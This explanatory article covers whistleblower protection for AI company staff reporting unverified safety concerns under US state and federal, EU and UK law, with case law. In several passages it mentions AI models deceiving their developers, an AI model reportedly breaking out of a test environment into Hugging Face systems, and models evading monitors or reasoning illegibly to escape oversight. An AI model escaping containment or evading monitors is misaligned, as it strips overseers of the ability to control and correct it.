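# Protected disclosure for AI company staff: reporting unverified safety concerns to regulators, legislators and the public

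## Who discloses, to whom, and what "unverified" means

A protected disclosure is a report of a danger or wrong that someone learned of through work, and for which the law forbids their employer to punish them. Making one is commonly called whistleblowing. The United States has had whistleblower laws for decades, usually one for each industry or type of offence. Since 2025, California, Connecticut and Illinois have passed versions for the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence, and a federal bill is pending in Congress.

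People who build and test AI systems often see signs of danger before anyone can tell whether the danger is real. The records may have gaps, the test may have been faulty, or the harm may be years away. An unverified concern is a claim of danger that neither the person raising it nor anyone independent has yet confirmed. Whether the law protects someone who discloses such a concern depends on who they are, whom they tell, what the claim is about and how good their grounds are.

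### What insiders can see

Researchers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, so they know the results before release. Security staff hold the network logs and guard the model's weights, the trained numbers a thief would need to copy the model. The Institute for Law & AI notes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that frontier companies frequently rely on contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its failures. Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, are independent organisations that a company lets test its models or investigate an incident, and they see only what the company chooses to show them.

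Public authorities see much less. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But nearly every item in the definition of such an incident requires harm to have already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A near miss, in which a model escaped its test environment and hurt nobody, may therefore never have to be reported. Frontier developers with more than $500 million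 in yearly revenue also send the state quarterly summaries of their risk assessments, but they write the summaries themselves. Authorities will learn of many pre-release problems only if the company volunteers them or an insider comes forward.

Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, argues that investigators rely most on insiders in industries with few rules, and cites US Department of Justice figures on fraud. Between 1987 and 2023, whistleblowers' tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, around 70% of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases. This is good evidence that insiders find what investigators miss, but it applies only partly to AI. Fraud leaves invoices to check, while an engineer with a worrying log file may have no such paper trail. US fraud law also pays successful whistleblowers a share of the recovery, whereas the federal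 AI bill offers no award.

### Disclosure, retaliation and the three channels

Disclosure means passing on information about a risk or wrongdoing that one learned of through work. Telling a manager counts, and so does posting the same facts online.

Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm that an employer does to someone because of a disclosure. New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law (*Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*), defines it broadly. The definition includes harm to a former employee's future job prospects and threats to report a worker's immigration status, which matters in an industry that recruits from all over the world. A ban on retaliation gives a dismissed worker a legal claim, for reinstatement or lost pay for example, but it can't physically prevent the dismissal. The worker may still have to fight over the employer's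 real motive, as in the disputed dismissal of an OpenAI safety executive in January 2026.

A channel is a route for a disclosure, and there are three:

- Internal: the employer. This can be a supervisor, a colleague with authority to look into the matter, or the anonymous reporting process that SB 53 requires of large developers.
- External: a public authority or a legislator. Under the New York statute the term "public body" covers regulators, police, prosecutors and courts, and also Congress and the state legislatures, down to individual members and their staff.
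- Public: the press, or everyone at once.

None of SB 53, the New York statute or, as Luskin describes it, the federal bill lists journalists among the people to whom an employee may safely speak. So a disclosure that is protected in an email to the attorney general can lose that protection if the employee sends it to a newspaper instead. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not illegal. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that this is still broadly the case.

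### Three kinds of unverified concern

People use "unverified" for three rather different situations.

Sometimes the person has observed a fact that nobody has yet corroborated. For example, a tester might see a colleague delete a failed result from a document being sent to a regulator. The tester knows what happened but has no second witness or saved copy. Checking the file's history would probably settle it.

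Sometimes the person has inferred a problem from partial evidence. The tester remembers running 43 tests, but the document lists 40, so she concludes that someone removed three. She did not see anyone delete them, and they may have been duplicates. Confirming her conclusion requires ruling out the innocent explanations, often with records that belong to another team.

Sometimes the concern is a forecast. The tester believes that if the company trains its next model the same way, the model will be able to help a novice make a biological weapon. She bases this on a trend in test scores and her own judgement, and no file could confirm it today.

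The statutes do not use these labels, but they treat the three situations differently, mainly because most US whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking. California's general law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation. An observed fact fits easily, because a violation is something that has happened or is happening. An inference can also fit, even if it proves wrong, as long as the employee sincerely believes it and a person with the same knowledge and training could believe it too. Disputes about inferences will therefore be about how much evidence the employee had. A forecast usually does not fit, because nobody has broken a law yet.

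Some legislators have protected reports of danger as well as reports of illegality. The usual phrase is "substantial and specific danger", which comes from federal whistleblower law. A danger can exist before any harm does, so a forecast may qualify, although the word "specific" probably excludes a general worry about where the technology is heading. SB 53 sets a stricter test. Where no law has been broken, it protects only certain safety staff, and only when the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. Staff who report a forecast therefore have to estimate the scale of the harm, which those who report a violation of SB 53 need not do. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this will deter people from reporting, since AI risks are new and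 probabilistic and their size is very hard to calculate.

On balance, it seems right to protect forecasts of harm from AI, but only those with stated grounds. A forecast is the only kind of report that can arrive before the first accident, which for AI might be a large one. A law that protects only reports of violations will mostly help people who report accidents afterwards. Still, there is a decent case for holding forecasts to a higher standard than reports of observed facts. A mistaken report of fact can be settled by checking the records, while a wrong forecast may take years to disprove. Almost any disagreement about a company's strategy can also be phrased as a forecast, so if every sincere prediction were protected, an employer would find it hard to dismiss anyone who had lost an argument about a product launch.

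Whether a safety concern is verified can depend on when an employee reports it. Sayidali and colleagues describe a real incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. It exploited a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They consider it unclear whether current law would protect an employee who had spotted the risk beforehand and told a government body. A warning about the same danger would have been a forecast before the breakout, an inference soon after it if it came from someone with a few of the logs, and an established fact once the company had traced the model's steps.

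### The engineer's case

In this invented case, an engineer at a frontier developer maintains the machines on which the company tests unreleased models. A model under test should be able to reach only computers inside a closed environment. She finds log entries that suggest a connection to an outside computer, followed by a gap in the log. When the log resumes, the connection has gone. She cannot tell whether the model opened the connection, whether any data passed through it, or who owns the outside computer. Other records would probably answer these questions, but she does not have access to them. She tells her manager, who replies that the company is handling it and gives no details. As far as she knows, nobody has been harmed.

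Her concern starts from the log entries and the gap, which she observed. She infers that the model reached an outside computer, but a tester may have allowed the connection on purpose, or a maintenance program may have made it. She also predicts that a model able to do this will do it again after release, with worse results.

If she reports only the entries and the gap, she is almost certainly right, but an official may see no danger in an incomplete log. Any official would take seriously a report that a model has escaped, but her evidence may not support that claim. The most defensible report separately states what she saw, what she concludes from it and which records would show if she is wrong. It is also the most useful to whoever has to check it.

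The engineer can't tell from the manager's reply whether the company is acting. It may well be investigating and have good reasons to limit who knows, or it may be doing nothing. She has no way of finding out, and that could matter legally. According to Luskin, an "AI violation" under the federal bill would include an inadequate response to a concrete and specific risk, so she would have to judge whether a response she cannot see is adequate.

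### The laws and bills as of December 2026

Her position also depends on where she works and on what terms. SB 53 would not cover a contractor doing the same job, but the New York statute would in most cases.

The United States has no single whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants, and separate statutes cover nuclear energy, airlines and finance, among others, but none is specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 to fill the gap. In late September 2026 he tried to speed it through by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June he and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical text as an amendment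 to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished by mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

The states have moved faster. Connecticut's governor signed the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) on 27 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). The act's section on frontier developers' staff took effect on 1 October. Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The civil penalty is at most $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for companies of that size.

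Illinois followed on 6 July, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The whistleblower section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect with the rest of the Act on 1 January 2027, though several duties, including the published safety frameworks and outside audits, begin only in 2028. The state's general Whistleblower Act already protects employees who in good faith tell their supervisor or a government agency of a substantial and specific danger. Illinois therefore protects more than reports of lawbreaking, as New York does, although Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only state that does so.

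New York's section 740 has had its present, wider form since 26 January 2022 (Nixon Peabody, *New York expands protections for whistleblowers*, 2021). The governor signed a new AI statute, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act requires developers to report incidents, but none of the ten sections in the amended text protects employees, so AI staff in New York will still depend on section 740.

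The European Union and the United Kingdom rely on general whistleblower laws that apply to AI companies along with everyone else.

| Place | Law or bill | Date | Status, December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | Whistleblower Protection Act and industry statutes | 1989 and various | In force | Protect federal staff, and private staff in certain industries or for certain offences |
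| US, federal | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced May 2025 | Pending bill | Would protect AI companies' staff and contractors who report dangers or violations |
| California | SB 53 | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Adds catastrophic risk to a general law on reports of illegality |
| New York | Labor Law, section 740 | October 2021 (current form) | In force since January 2022 | Protects staff and contractors who report illegality or danger |
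| New York | RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Obliges developers to report incidents; no employee protection |
| Connecticut | Public Act 26-15, section 2 | May 2026 | In force since October 2026 | Protects frontier developers' staff, with extra cover for safety staff |
| Illinois | Whistleblower Act | Danger reports covered since 2025 | In force | Protects employees who report illegality or danger in good faith |
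| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Adds AI-specific protection close to California's |
| European Union | Whistleblower Directive | 2019 | In force through national laws | Protects people who report breaches of listed EU laws, now including the AI Act |
| United Kingdom | Public Interest Disclosure Act | 1998 | In force | Protects workers who report offences or dangers to health and safety |

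## Who is protected, and for reporting what

Whistleblower laws differ mainly in whether they protect reports of danger or, like California's section 1102.5, only reports of lawbreaking. New York's section 740 used to be narrower still. Except in cases of health care fraud, its earlier wording, which Justia reproduces, protected a report only if the employer had broken a law and the violation created a substantial and specific danger to the public. Since January 2022, either a violation or such a danger has been enough.

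Few laws dictate how a company must train or test a model, so this divide matters a great deal for AI staff. It matters a little less in California now that SB 53 has made some unsafe conduct illegal. The Institute for Law & AI points out that any employee, whatever their job, can now report a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework or making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But creating a danger that the framework doesn't mention may still be legal.

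### What makes a danger "substantial and specific"

New York's statute and the federal bill both use this phrase, and SB 53 uses it with the adjectives in reverse order, but none of them defines it. The best guidance comes from a case about a federal employee, the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post in 2003 that underfunding had left her force short of officers. The department dismissed her, partly because of that interview.

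The court considers the likelihood and timing of the harm when judging whether a danger is specific, and its severity when judging whether the danger is substantial. A harm that could happen only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify, and a harm expected soon counts for much more than a distant one.

Chambers won because of a single remark that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The harm had already happened, she named its cause, and she had the expertise to judge. Her remark that she had asked for $8 million more in the next budget was not protected, because it described no particular danger. The court also held that a safety disclosure does not lose protection merely because it involves a policy disagreement. That should help AI staff, since an employer can describe almost any safety dispute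 as a disagreement about strategy.

A report can be protected before any harm has happened. The court cited a case in which an employee at an agency that transports nuclear weapons objected to a plan to put people without the right training in charge of safety, and gave enough detail to get a hearing. In another case, a designer of soldiers' body armour warned that real mines were far more powerful than those he had been told to design for, and the board that hears such cases ruled that his complaint was protected.

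The severity of an AI risk may not make up for its low probability. An employee might have good reason to think that a system has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, far more than in any of these cases. Yet a court following *Chambers* could find this danger substantial and still refuse protection because the danger is not specific enough. State courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of a federal statute, but they may well look to it for guidance.

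### SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk

Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, safety staff who report a lawful danger must have reasonable cause to believe that it results from a catastrophic risk. The definition, in section 1107 (also on FindLaw), has several elements, and a risk must satisfy all of them:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model. The company need not have released it.
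- The developer's activity would materially contribute to the harm. It need not be the only cause.
- A single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

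The definition excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form. It also excludes lawful federal government activity and harm that a model causes together with other software when the model's own contribution was not material. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to the government exclusion, noting that the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still killed people.

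The Institute notes that a risk of 49 deaths apparently falls short of California's threshold. So does a risk of exactly 50, but 49 deaths and two serious injuries would be enough, because the statute counts deaths and serious injuries together. In New York, significant harm to one person can be enough. California's threshold changed during drafting. One Assembly committee analysis of the bill put it at more than 100 deaths, and a later Assembly analysis put it at more than 50. The exact number probably matters less than the difficulty of estimating any such figure.

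The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up. If a model's bad medical advice killed hundreds of people in separate incidents over a year, no one incident would reach the threshold, and bad advice is also not one of the listed kinds of conduct. The Institute reads the human oversight rule as excluding any cyberattack that a person directs, however large. On that reading, an employee who feared that criminals would use the model to shut down hospitals would have no protection under this part of the law.

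Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, compares SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways and finds it weaker on every measure. The comparison is mostly fair, but Winshell is wrong to list SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs, because safety staff may report catastrophic risks, which by definition have not happened yet. The law's real weakness is that few risks qualify and few people may report them.

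### The federal bill, the United Kingdom and the European Union

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still a bill, has no casualty threshold. It would protect reports of an "AI violation", defined as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A breach of SB 53, a state law, would not count under the first part. A danger alone would not count under the second, because the employer must also have failed to respond appropriately to it.

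An "AI security vulnerability" is any lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise. An employee who reported that model weights were stored on a poorly guarded server would not need to show that anyone had tried to take them, or that taking them would hurt anyone. This is the lowest threshold in any of the American texts, and it suits unverified concerns.

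British law lists what a worker may report. According to the UK government's *Impact assessment whistleblowing protections against sexual harassment*, the list covers crimes, breaches of legal obligations, miscarriages of justice, danger to someone's health or safety, environmental damage, and the covering up of any of these. The failure can be past, present or likely in the future. Danger to one person is enough, but the worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Parliament added sexual harassment to the list from 6 April 2026. Before that, according to the UK government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*, workers had to argue that harassment fell under an existing heading, such as danger to health and safety. People with concerns about AI still have to argue that their concerns fall under one of the headings.

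The EU Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019) covers reports of unlawful acts and of acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without breaking its letter. People may report reasonable suspicions, and breaches that are "very likely to occur" as well as past ones. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the Directive to infringements of that Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* gives the text.

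Because the AI Act imposes safety duties, an employee in the EU who reports a suspected danger is often also reporting a suspected breach of the law. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. But Koivula and Koch, in a guide for potential whistleblowers, consider it unclear whether risks that arise only from internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of a model it has not released, would qualify. Much of the most worrying behaviour may appear at that stage.

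This protection covers reports of AI Act infringements only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. In July the EU postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but the amending text published by the Council of the EU (2026) left the date for Article 87 unchanged. Until the high-risk rules apply, someone who reports a company for ignoring them may have no breach to point to. Koivula and Koch also warn that some member states may be slow to bring the change into national law.

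### Who may report

SB 53 protects a report of a danger that breaks no law only if the report comes from a "covered employee", meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute sees two plausible readings of this definition. The broad reading covers anyone with information security duties, because theft of model weights can be such an incident. The narrow reading covers only members of the safety team, or even only those who work on catastrophic risks. No court appears to have settled the question, so an employee near the boundary can't be sure she is covered before she reports. In New York, a report qualifies whether or not its subject is part of the employee's job.

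The table leaves out the Connecticut and Illinois AI acts and compares the American texts that differ most with the EU Directive.

| Who reports | California | New York | Federal bill | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety employee | Violations and catastrophic risks | Violations and dangers | AI violations and security vulnerabilities | Breaches of listed EU laws |
| Other employee | Violations only | Same as above | Same as above | Same as above |
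| Individual contractor | No, unless a court treats the person as an employee | Yes, if not an employer in their own right | Yes | Yes |
| Former staff | SB 53 does not mention them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluator's staff | No | Probably not against the developer | Probably not against the developer | Yes, in most cases |
| Relative of the reporter | Only a relative who works for the same employer, under the general law | No | No | Yes, against work-related retaliation |

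The most serious gap in US protection is for outside evaluators. A METR researcher who tests a company's model works for METR. New York law protects reports about a worker's own employer and forbids retaliation by that employer, so an AI company that cut off METR's access in retaliation would probably not violate it. The federal bill has much the same result because it defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for work. A freelance tester whom the developer hires directly would be better protected under both.

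The EU Directive covers people who work under a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects organisations that the reporter works for, so an evaluator that lost a contract because one of its staff reported a breach could have a claim of its own. Koivula and Koch add that EU law must govern the working relationship, so the Directive does not protect staff in San Francisco on American contracts, even if the model is sold in Europe.

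### The engineer's case and two harder ones

The table assumes that the engineer with the suspicious log is a direct employee and that the law in question applies to her contract.

| Law or bill | Is she in scope? | Does her concern fit? |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Yes | Only if she can link it to a violation, such as a breach of the company's published framework |
| California, SB 53 | Probably, since she maintains the machines that contain the model | Doubtful. Evading control is a listed kind of conduct, but nothing in the log suggests harm on the required scale |
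| New York, section 740 | Yes | Arguable. The event is recent and specific, but she cannot yet show that harm is likely |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Yes | Arguable, for the same reason |
| Federal bill | Yes | Good, as a possible security vulnerability. Weaker as an AI violation, since she cannot see how the company responded |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Arguable, if she can link the event to someone's safety or to a legal duty |
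| EU Directive | Yes | Good if it points to inadequate cybersecurity, but uncertain for a model in internal use only |

The federal bill, which is not yet law, would protect her best. A connection that a model should not have been able to open is, on its face, a security lapse that could let somebody take the model, so she would not have to decide whether the model had "escaped".

Suppose a colleague objects to a new model design that would run faster by reasoning in numbers no person can read. Current models often write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of deception. No law forbids the new design. Section 1102.5 would not protect the colleague unless the company's published framework promised to monitor the model's reasoning, in which case abandoning that check could be a violation. SB 53 would require a believable path from unreadable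 reasoning to a disaster with more than 50 casualties, which is a demanding standard for someone objecting to the removal of a safeguard.

New York looks more promising, and the nuclear transport case is the closest parallel, since that employee also objected to a change that weakened a layer of safety. The colleague's chances would depend on how specific the report was. A court would have more to assess in a report that reading the model's reasoning had caught four attempts at sabotage in the past month, and that no other check had caught any of them, than in a general worry like "We will lose oversight." Under the EU Directive, the colleague would have a case if the company had skipped its risk assessment, but there might be no breach to report if the company had done a serious assessment and reached a different conclusion.

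A forecast is harder still to protect. Suppose a researcher believes that systems built in three or four years may escape human control, and that the company's research is bringing this closer. Probably none of these laws would protect the researcher. Under *Chambers*, the harm is too distant and depends on too many conditions. SB 53 lists loss of control by name, but the danger must still be specific. The EU Directive requires a breach that is very likely, and UK law a failure that is at least likely. Many signers of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter feared this kind of outcome, and the laws passed since then would do little for them if they reported only that fear. The researcher would have a stronger case with evidence about a particular system, for example if the current model had evaded its monitors in tests and the company planned to train a larger one in the same way next month.

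### Should the law protect reports of lawful danger?

The case for protecting AI company staff who report unverified safety concerns starts from two well-supported premises. The first is that serious risks from AI often involve no violation of the law, though this is less often true in California and the EU than it was two years ago. The second is that insiders can see the risks of unreleased models before anyone else.

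Another premise is that fear of punishment keeps some insiders quiet and that legal protection would change this. Winshell quotes Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until Google fired her, as having been "so terrified" of never getting another job in tech. Her fear supports the first part of the premise but casts some doubt on the second, because banning employers from retaliating against their own staff does little to stop other companies from quietly declining to hire them.

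The weakest premise is that somebody can act on the report. The Institute observes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene where no law has been broken, that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make companies change course, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Reporting lawful hazards works well in aviation partly because a regulator can ground an aircraft, whereas a report about AI may be filed and lead to no action. But officials who learn of a danger can warn legislators or other agencies, and the same protection covers reports to managers, who can fix the problem themselves.

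The main objection is that "danger" is too vague for employers to follow. A company can look up whether a law forbids something, but has no similar way to check whether a researcher's worry amounts to a danger. A manager who wants to dismiss a difficult employee would have to guess how a court might later classify complaints from months before. AI companies are unusually exposed to this problem because so many of their staff have strong views about risk. A cautious employer might respond by discouraging staff from discussing risk at all.

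Part of this objection is easy to answer. These laws only forbid a company to punish people for protected complaints, so it doesn't have to classify every complaint, and it can still dismiss someone for a sound, unrelated reason. Courts have also managed to apply the phrase. In *Chambers*, the judges separated a protected remark about accidents from an unprotected one about budgets, both from the same interview. But they had evidence of an increase in accidents. AI has no comparable record from which to estimate how likely a disaster is, and competent researchers disagree widely about it. The objection is therefore fairly strong against protecting forecasts, but much weaker against protecting reports of something that has happened in a particular system.

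SB 53's casualty threshold mostly replaces an unclear word with a number that neither side can estimate. Luskin expects the law's qualifications to make litigation long and expensive. It seems better to ask for the kind of detail favored in *Chambers*, namely what has happened or which present conditions make harm likely. Employers could apply that test without estimating hypothetical casualties. But the test would exclude some warnings that turn out to be true, including some about the largest harms, and a legislature that adopted it should do so knowing this.

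## How sure an employee must be

An employee can report the kind of danger a law covers and still lose protection because her grounds were too weak. Most laws require her to have a reasonable belief, and few require her to prove that she is right. Courts have disagreed mainly about how much she must check before reporting.

The possible thresholds run from good faith, the weakest, up to proof.

| Threshold | What the employee needs | Where it applies |
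|---|---|---|
| Good faith | An honest belief, whatever its grounds | Illinois's Whistleblower Act; access to the internal channel under SB 53 |
| Reasonable belief | An honest belief that a person with the same knowledge and training could share | Protection from retaliation in California and New York; the federal bill; the United Kingdom; the EU Directive |
| Credible evidence | Material that would persuade an outsider, or at least a serious attempt to check | In part, the case law of the European Court of Human Rights |
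| Proof | A violation or danger that turns out to be real | New York until January 2022 |

Good faith and reasonable belief are easy to confuse. Luskin writes that the federal bill requires only that whistleblowers act in good faith, but the text introduced in the U.S. Congress protects reports of conduct that the person "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation or security vulnerability. An employee might be sincerely convinced that a model has turned malicious because its answers have begun to feel hostile. She would meet a good-faith test, such as the older rule for US nuclear contractors quoted in the Department of Energy's *Matter of Roger W. Hardwick*, but would probably fail a test of reasonable belief. European judges also use "good faith" to cover a person's motives, which gives the phrase a wider meaning than in American statutes.

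### What makes a belief reasonable

The Administrative Review Board's decision in *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011) is one of the fullest American treatments of how sure an employee must be. The Board, part of the US Department of Labor, hears appeals in many whistleblower cases. Kathy Sylvester and Theresa Neuschafer worked for Parexel, a company that tests medicines for drug makers. In 2006 they reported that colleagues were falsifying test times on trial subjects' charts. A manager told Neuschafer that it was "no big deal", and within months the company dismissed both women. They claimed protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers reports of several kinds of corporate fraud.

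A Labor Department judge rejected their claims, partly because they had not described an actual violation. The judge considered allegations of fraud speculative until the authorities took enforcement action. The Board reversed the ruling, holding that an employee needs only a reasonable belief, which it divided into subjective and objective parts.

The subjective half of the test requires that the employee actually believed the conduct was a violation. According to a U.S. Department of Labor case digest, this is the same as the old good-faith test. A claim can still fail on this requirement, as part of one did in the Court of Appeal case *Kilraine v Wandsworth LB* (2018). An education manager at a London council had complained by email that her line manager dismissed a concern about children's safety. At the tribunal, neither her witness statement nor the agreed list of issues named any legal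 duty that she had thought the council was breaching. Her lawyers proposed one at the hearing, but the tribunal treated it as invented after the fact and struck out that part of the claim.

The objective half of the test depends on what a reasonable person with the same training and experience would have believed in the same circumstances. The Administrative Review Board noted that a court had excused an employee with little education for relying on what her employer told her, and had suggested that a legal expert might face a higher standard. AI companies employ many specialists, who could also face a higher standard. A security engineer who mistakes a routine software update for an intrusion will find it harder than an office manager would to show that the mistake was reasonable.

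The Board also held that an employee may report a violation that has not happened yet if she reasonably believes, based on facts she knows, that it is likely. She does not have to explain the grounds for her belief when she reports it. The employers' law firm Seyfarth warned that complainants would now argue that they could justify their complaints later. That worry is fair, since a manager can hardly tell whether the law protects an unexplained complaint. Relying on this rule is also risky for the employee, because grounds she never wrote down are difficult to distinguish from grounds her lawyer thought of afterwards.

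The Board settled the test but did not decide whether the women's belief met it, because it took their account as true and sent the case back for further hearings. The decision could matter a good deal for AI staff, because the federal bill uses the same words, "reasonably believes", and would send complaints to the Labor Department first.

The courts that hear federal employees' cases have been stricter. In 1992 John White, an education specialist at Nellis Air Force Base, criticised new quality standards for the colleges that taught there, saying they would reduce the courses on offer. His supervisor moved him to another post for 120 days. The board that hears such disputes ruled for White because he knew the programme well and colleagues in similar jobs shared his view. The Federal Circuit overturned that ruling in *Lachance v. White* (1999). It held that White's belief was reasonable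 only if a disinterested observer, knowing the essential facts that White knew and any that were "readily ascertainable" by him, could reasonably conclude that the Air Force was guilty of gross mismanagement. The same court finally ruled against White in *White v. Dep't of the Air Force* (2004).

As with *Chambers*, a judge applying a new AI law may well borrow this test. Colleagues' agreement would then count for something but not be enough, so a worried researcher could not rely simply on the number of people who had signed an open letter. The observer is also assumed to know "readily ascertainable" facts, meaning whatever the employee could easily have looked up. An employee who ignores a file on her own desk would therefore probably fail the test, even though the statute for federal employees mentions no duty to investigate.

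The judges in White's case also presumed that officials act properly unless there is "irrefragable proof to the contrary", which nearly required the employee to prove her claim. Congress wrote the disinterested-observer test into the statute in 2012 but also provided that substantial evidence is enough to overcome the presumption.

### Honest mistakes and claims without facts

British courts have been generous to people who get the law wrong. *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), a Court of Appeal case, concerned an American lecturer at a London college. His students told him that his predecessor had separated Muslims from non-Muslims in class and had said he wished London would suffer an attack like that of 11 September. Babula contacted the CIA and the FBI, and later the police. A tribunal chairman ruled that the law did not protect him, because the remarks might have stirred up religious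 hatred, which was not yet a crime, but not racial hatred, which was. Under an earlier case, *Kraus v Penna*, an employee had to be right that the legal duty existed.

The Court of Appeal rejected that rule. Mondaq's *Protection When Whistle Blows But No Foul* quotes Lord Justice Wall's holding that "a belief may be reasonably held and yet be wrong". Guy Dehn, then director of the charity Public Concern at Work, told the Law Gazette that the old rule, taken seriously, had meant that employees needed legal advice before they blew the whistle. This matters for AI staff because the statutes are new and courts have hardly interpreted them. If California judges took the same approach, an engineer who reported a breach of her company's safety framework would not lose protection merely because a court later read the framework differently.

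A sincere and reasonable belief is not enough in Britain if the report contains no facts, because the law protects a disclosure of "information". One tribunal gave the example of a hospital, where telling a manager that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks and that needles were lying around yesterday conveys information, but saying "You are not complying with Health and Safety requirements" does not. Tribunals then began to treat information and allegation as opposites and reject any complaint that sounded like an accusation, until the Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine* that a statement can be both. The statement must have "sufficient factual content and specificity" to tend to show one of the kinds of wrongdoing the law lists. Kilraine's own letter failed because it spoke only of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour", which could mean almost anything.

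The context can supply facts that a statement leaves out. Lord Justice Sales gave the example of a worker who takes a manager to the ward, points to the needles and says that the hospital is breaking the rules. By the same reasoning, an email saying only "Our containment has failed" would probably be too vague, but the same sentence would probably be adequate if the email included a copy of the log.

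British law sets a higher bar for reports to the regulators that the government has designated to receive them. The worker must also reasonably believe that the information, and any allegation in it, is "substantially true". Someone who passes on a colleague's worrying account might meet the test for a report to the employer but not this one.

### The duty to check first

The European Court of Human Rights goes further and expects whistleblowers to verify what they report. Its most demanding decision is *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021). The court hears complaints against states, so an employee reaches it only after national courts have upheld the punishment.

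Lothar Gawlik was deputy chief physician for internal medicine at Liechtenstein's only public hospital. On 9 September 2014 he searched its electronic records and found that four patients had died after receiving morphine. He concluded that his superior had deliberately ended their lives. He told the head of a parliamentary oversight committee the same day and, on that politician's advice, filed a criminal complaint two days later. He soon added six more patients to his allegations. Police seized the paper files, the only records with full details of the patients' condition. Two outside experts read them and found that the patients had been dying of their illnesses and had received morphine for pain and breathlessness. The hospital dismissed Gawlik without notice, and because his residence permit depended on the job, he and his family had to leave the country.

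In Gawlik v. Liechtenstein, the European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that the dismissal of Gawlik, a deputy chief physician, had not violated his freedom of expression. The court accepted that he believed what he reported, had no improper motive, and could not have been expected to raise the matter with the man he suspected. But it held that a whistleblower must check, "to the extent permitted by the circumstances", that the information is accurate and reliable. Gawlik knew that the electronic patient files were incomplete, and as deputy chief he could have checked the paper ones at any time.

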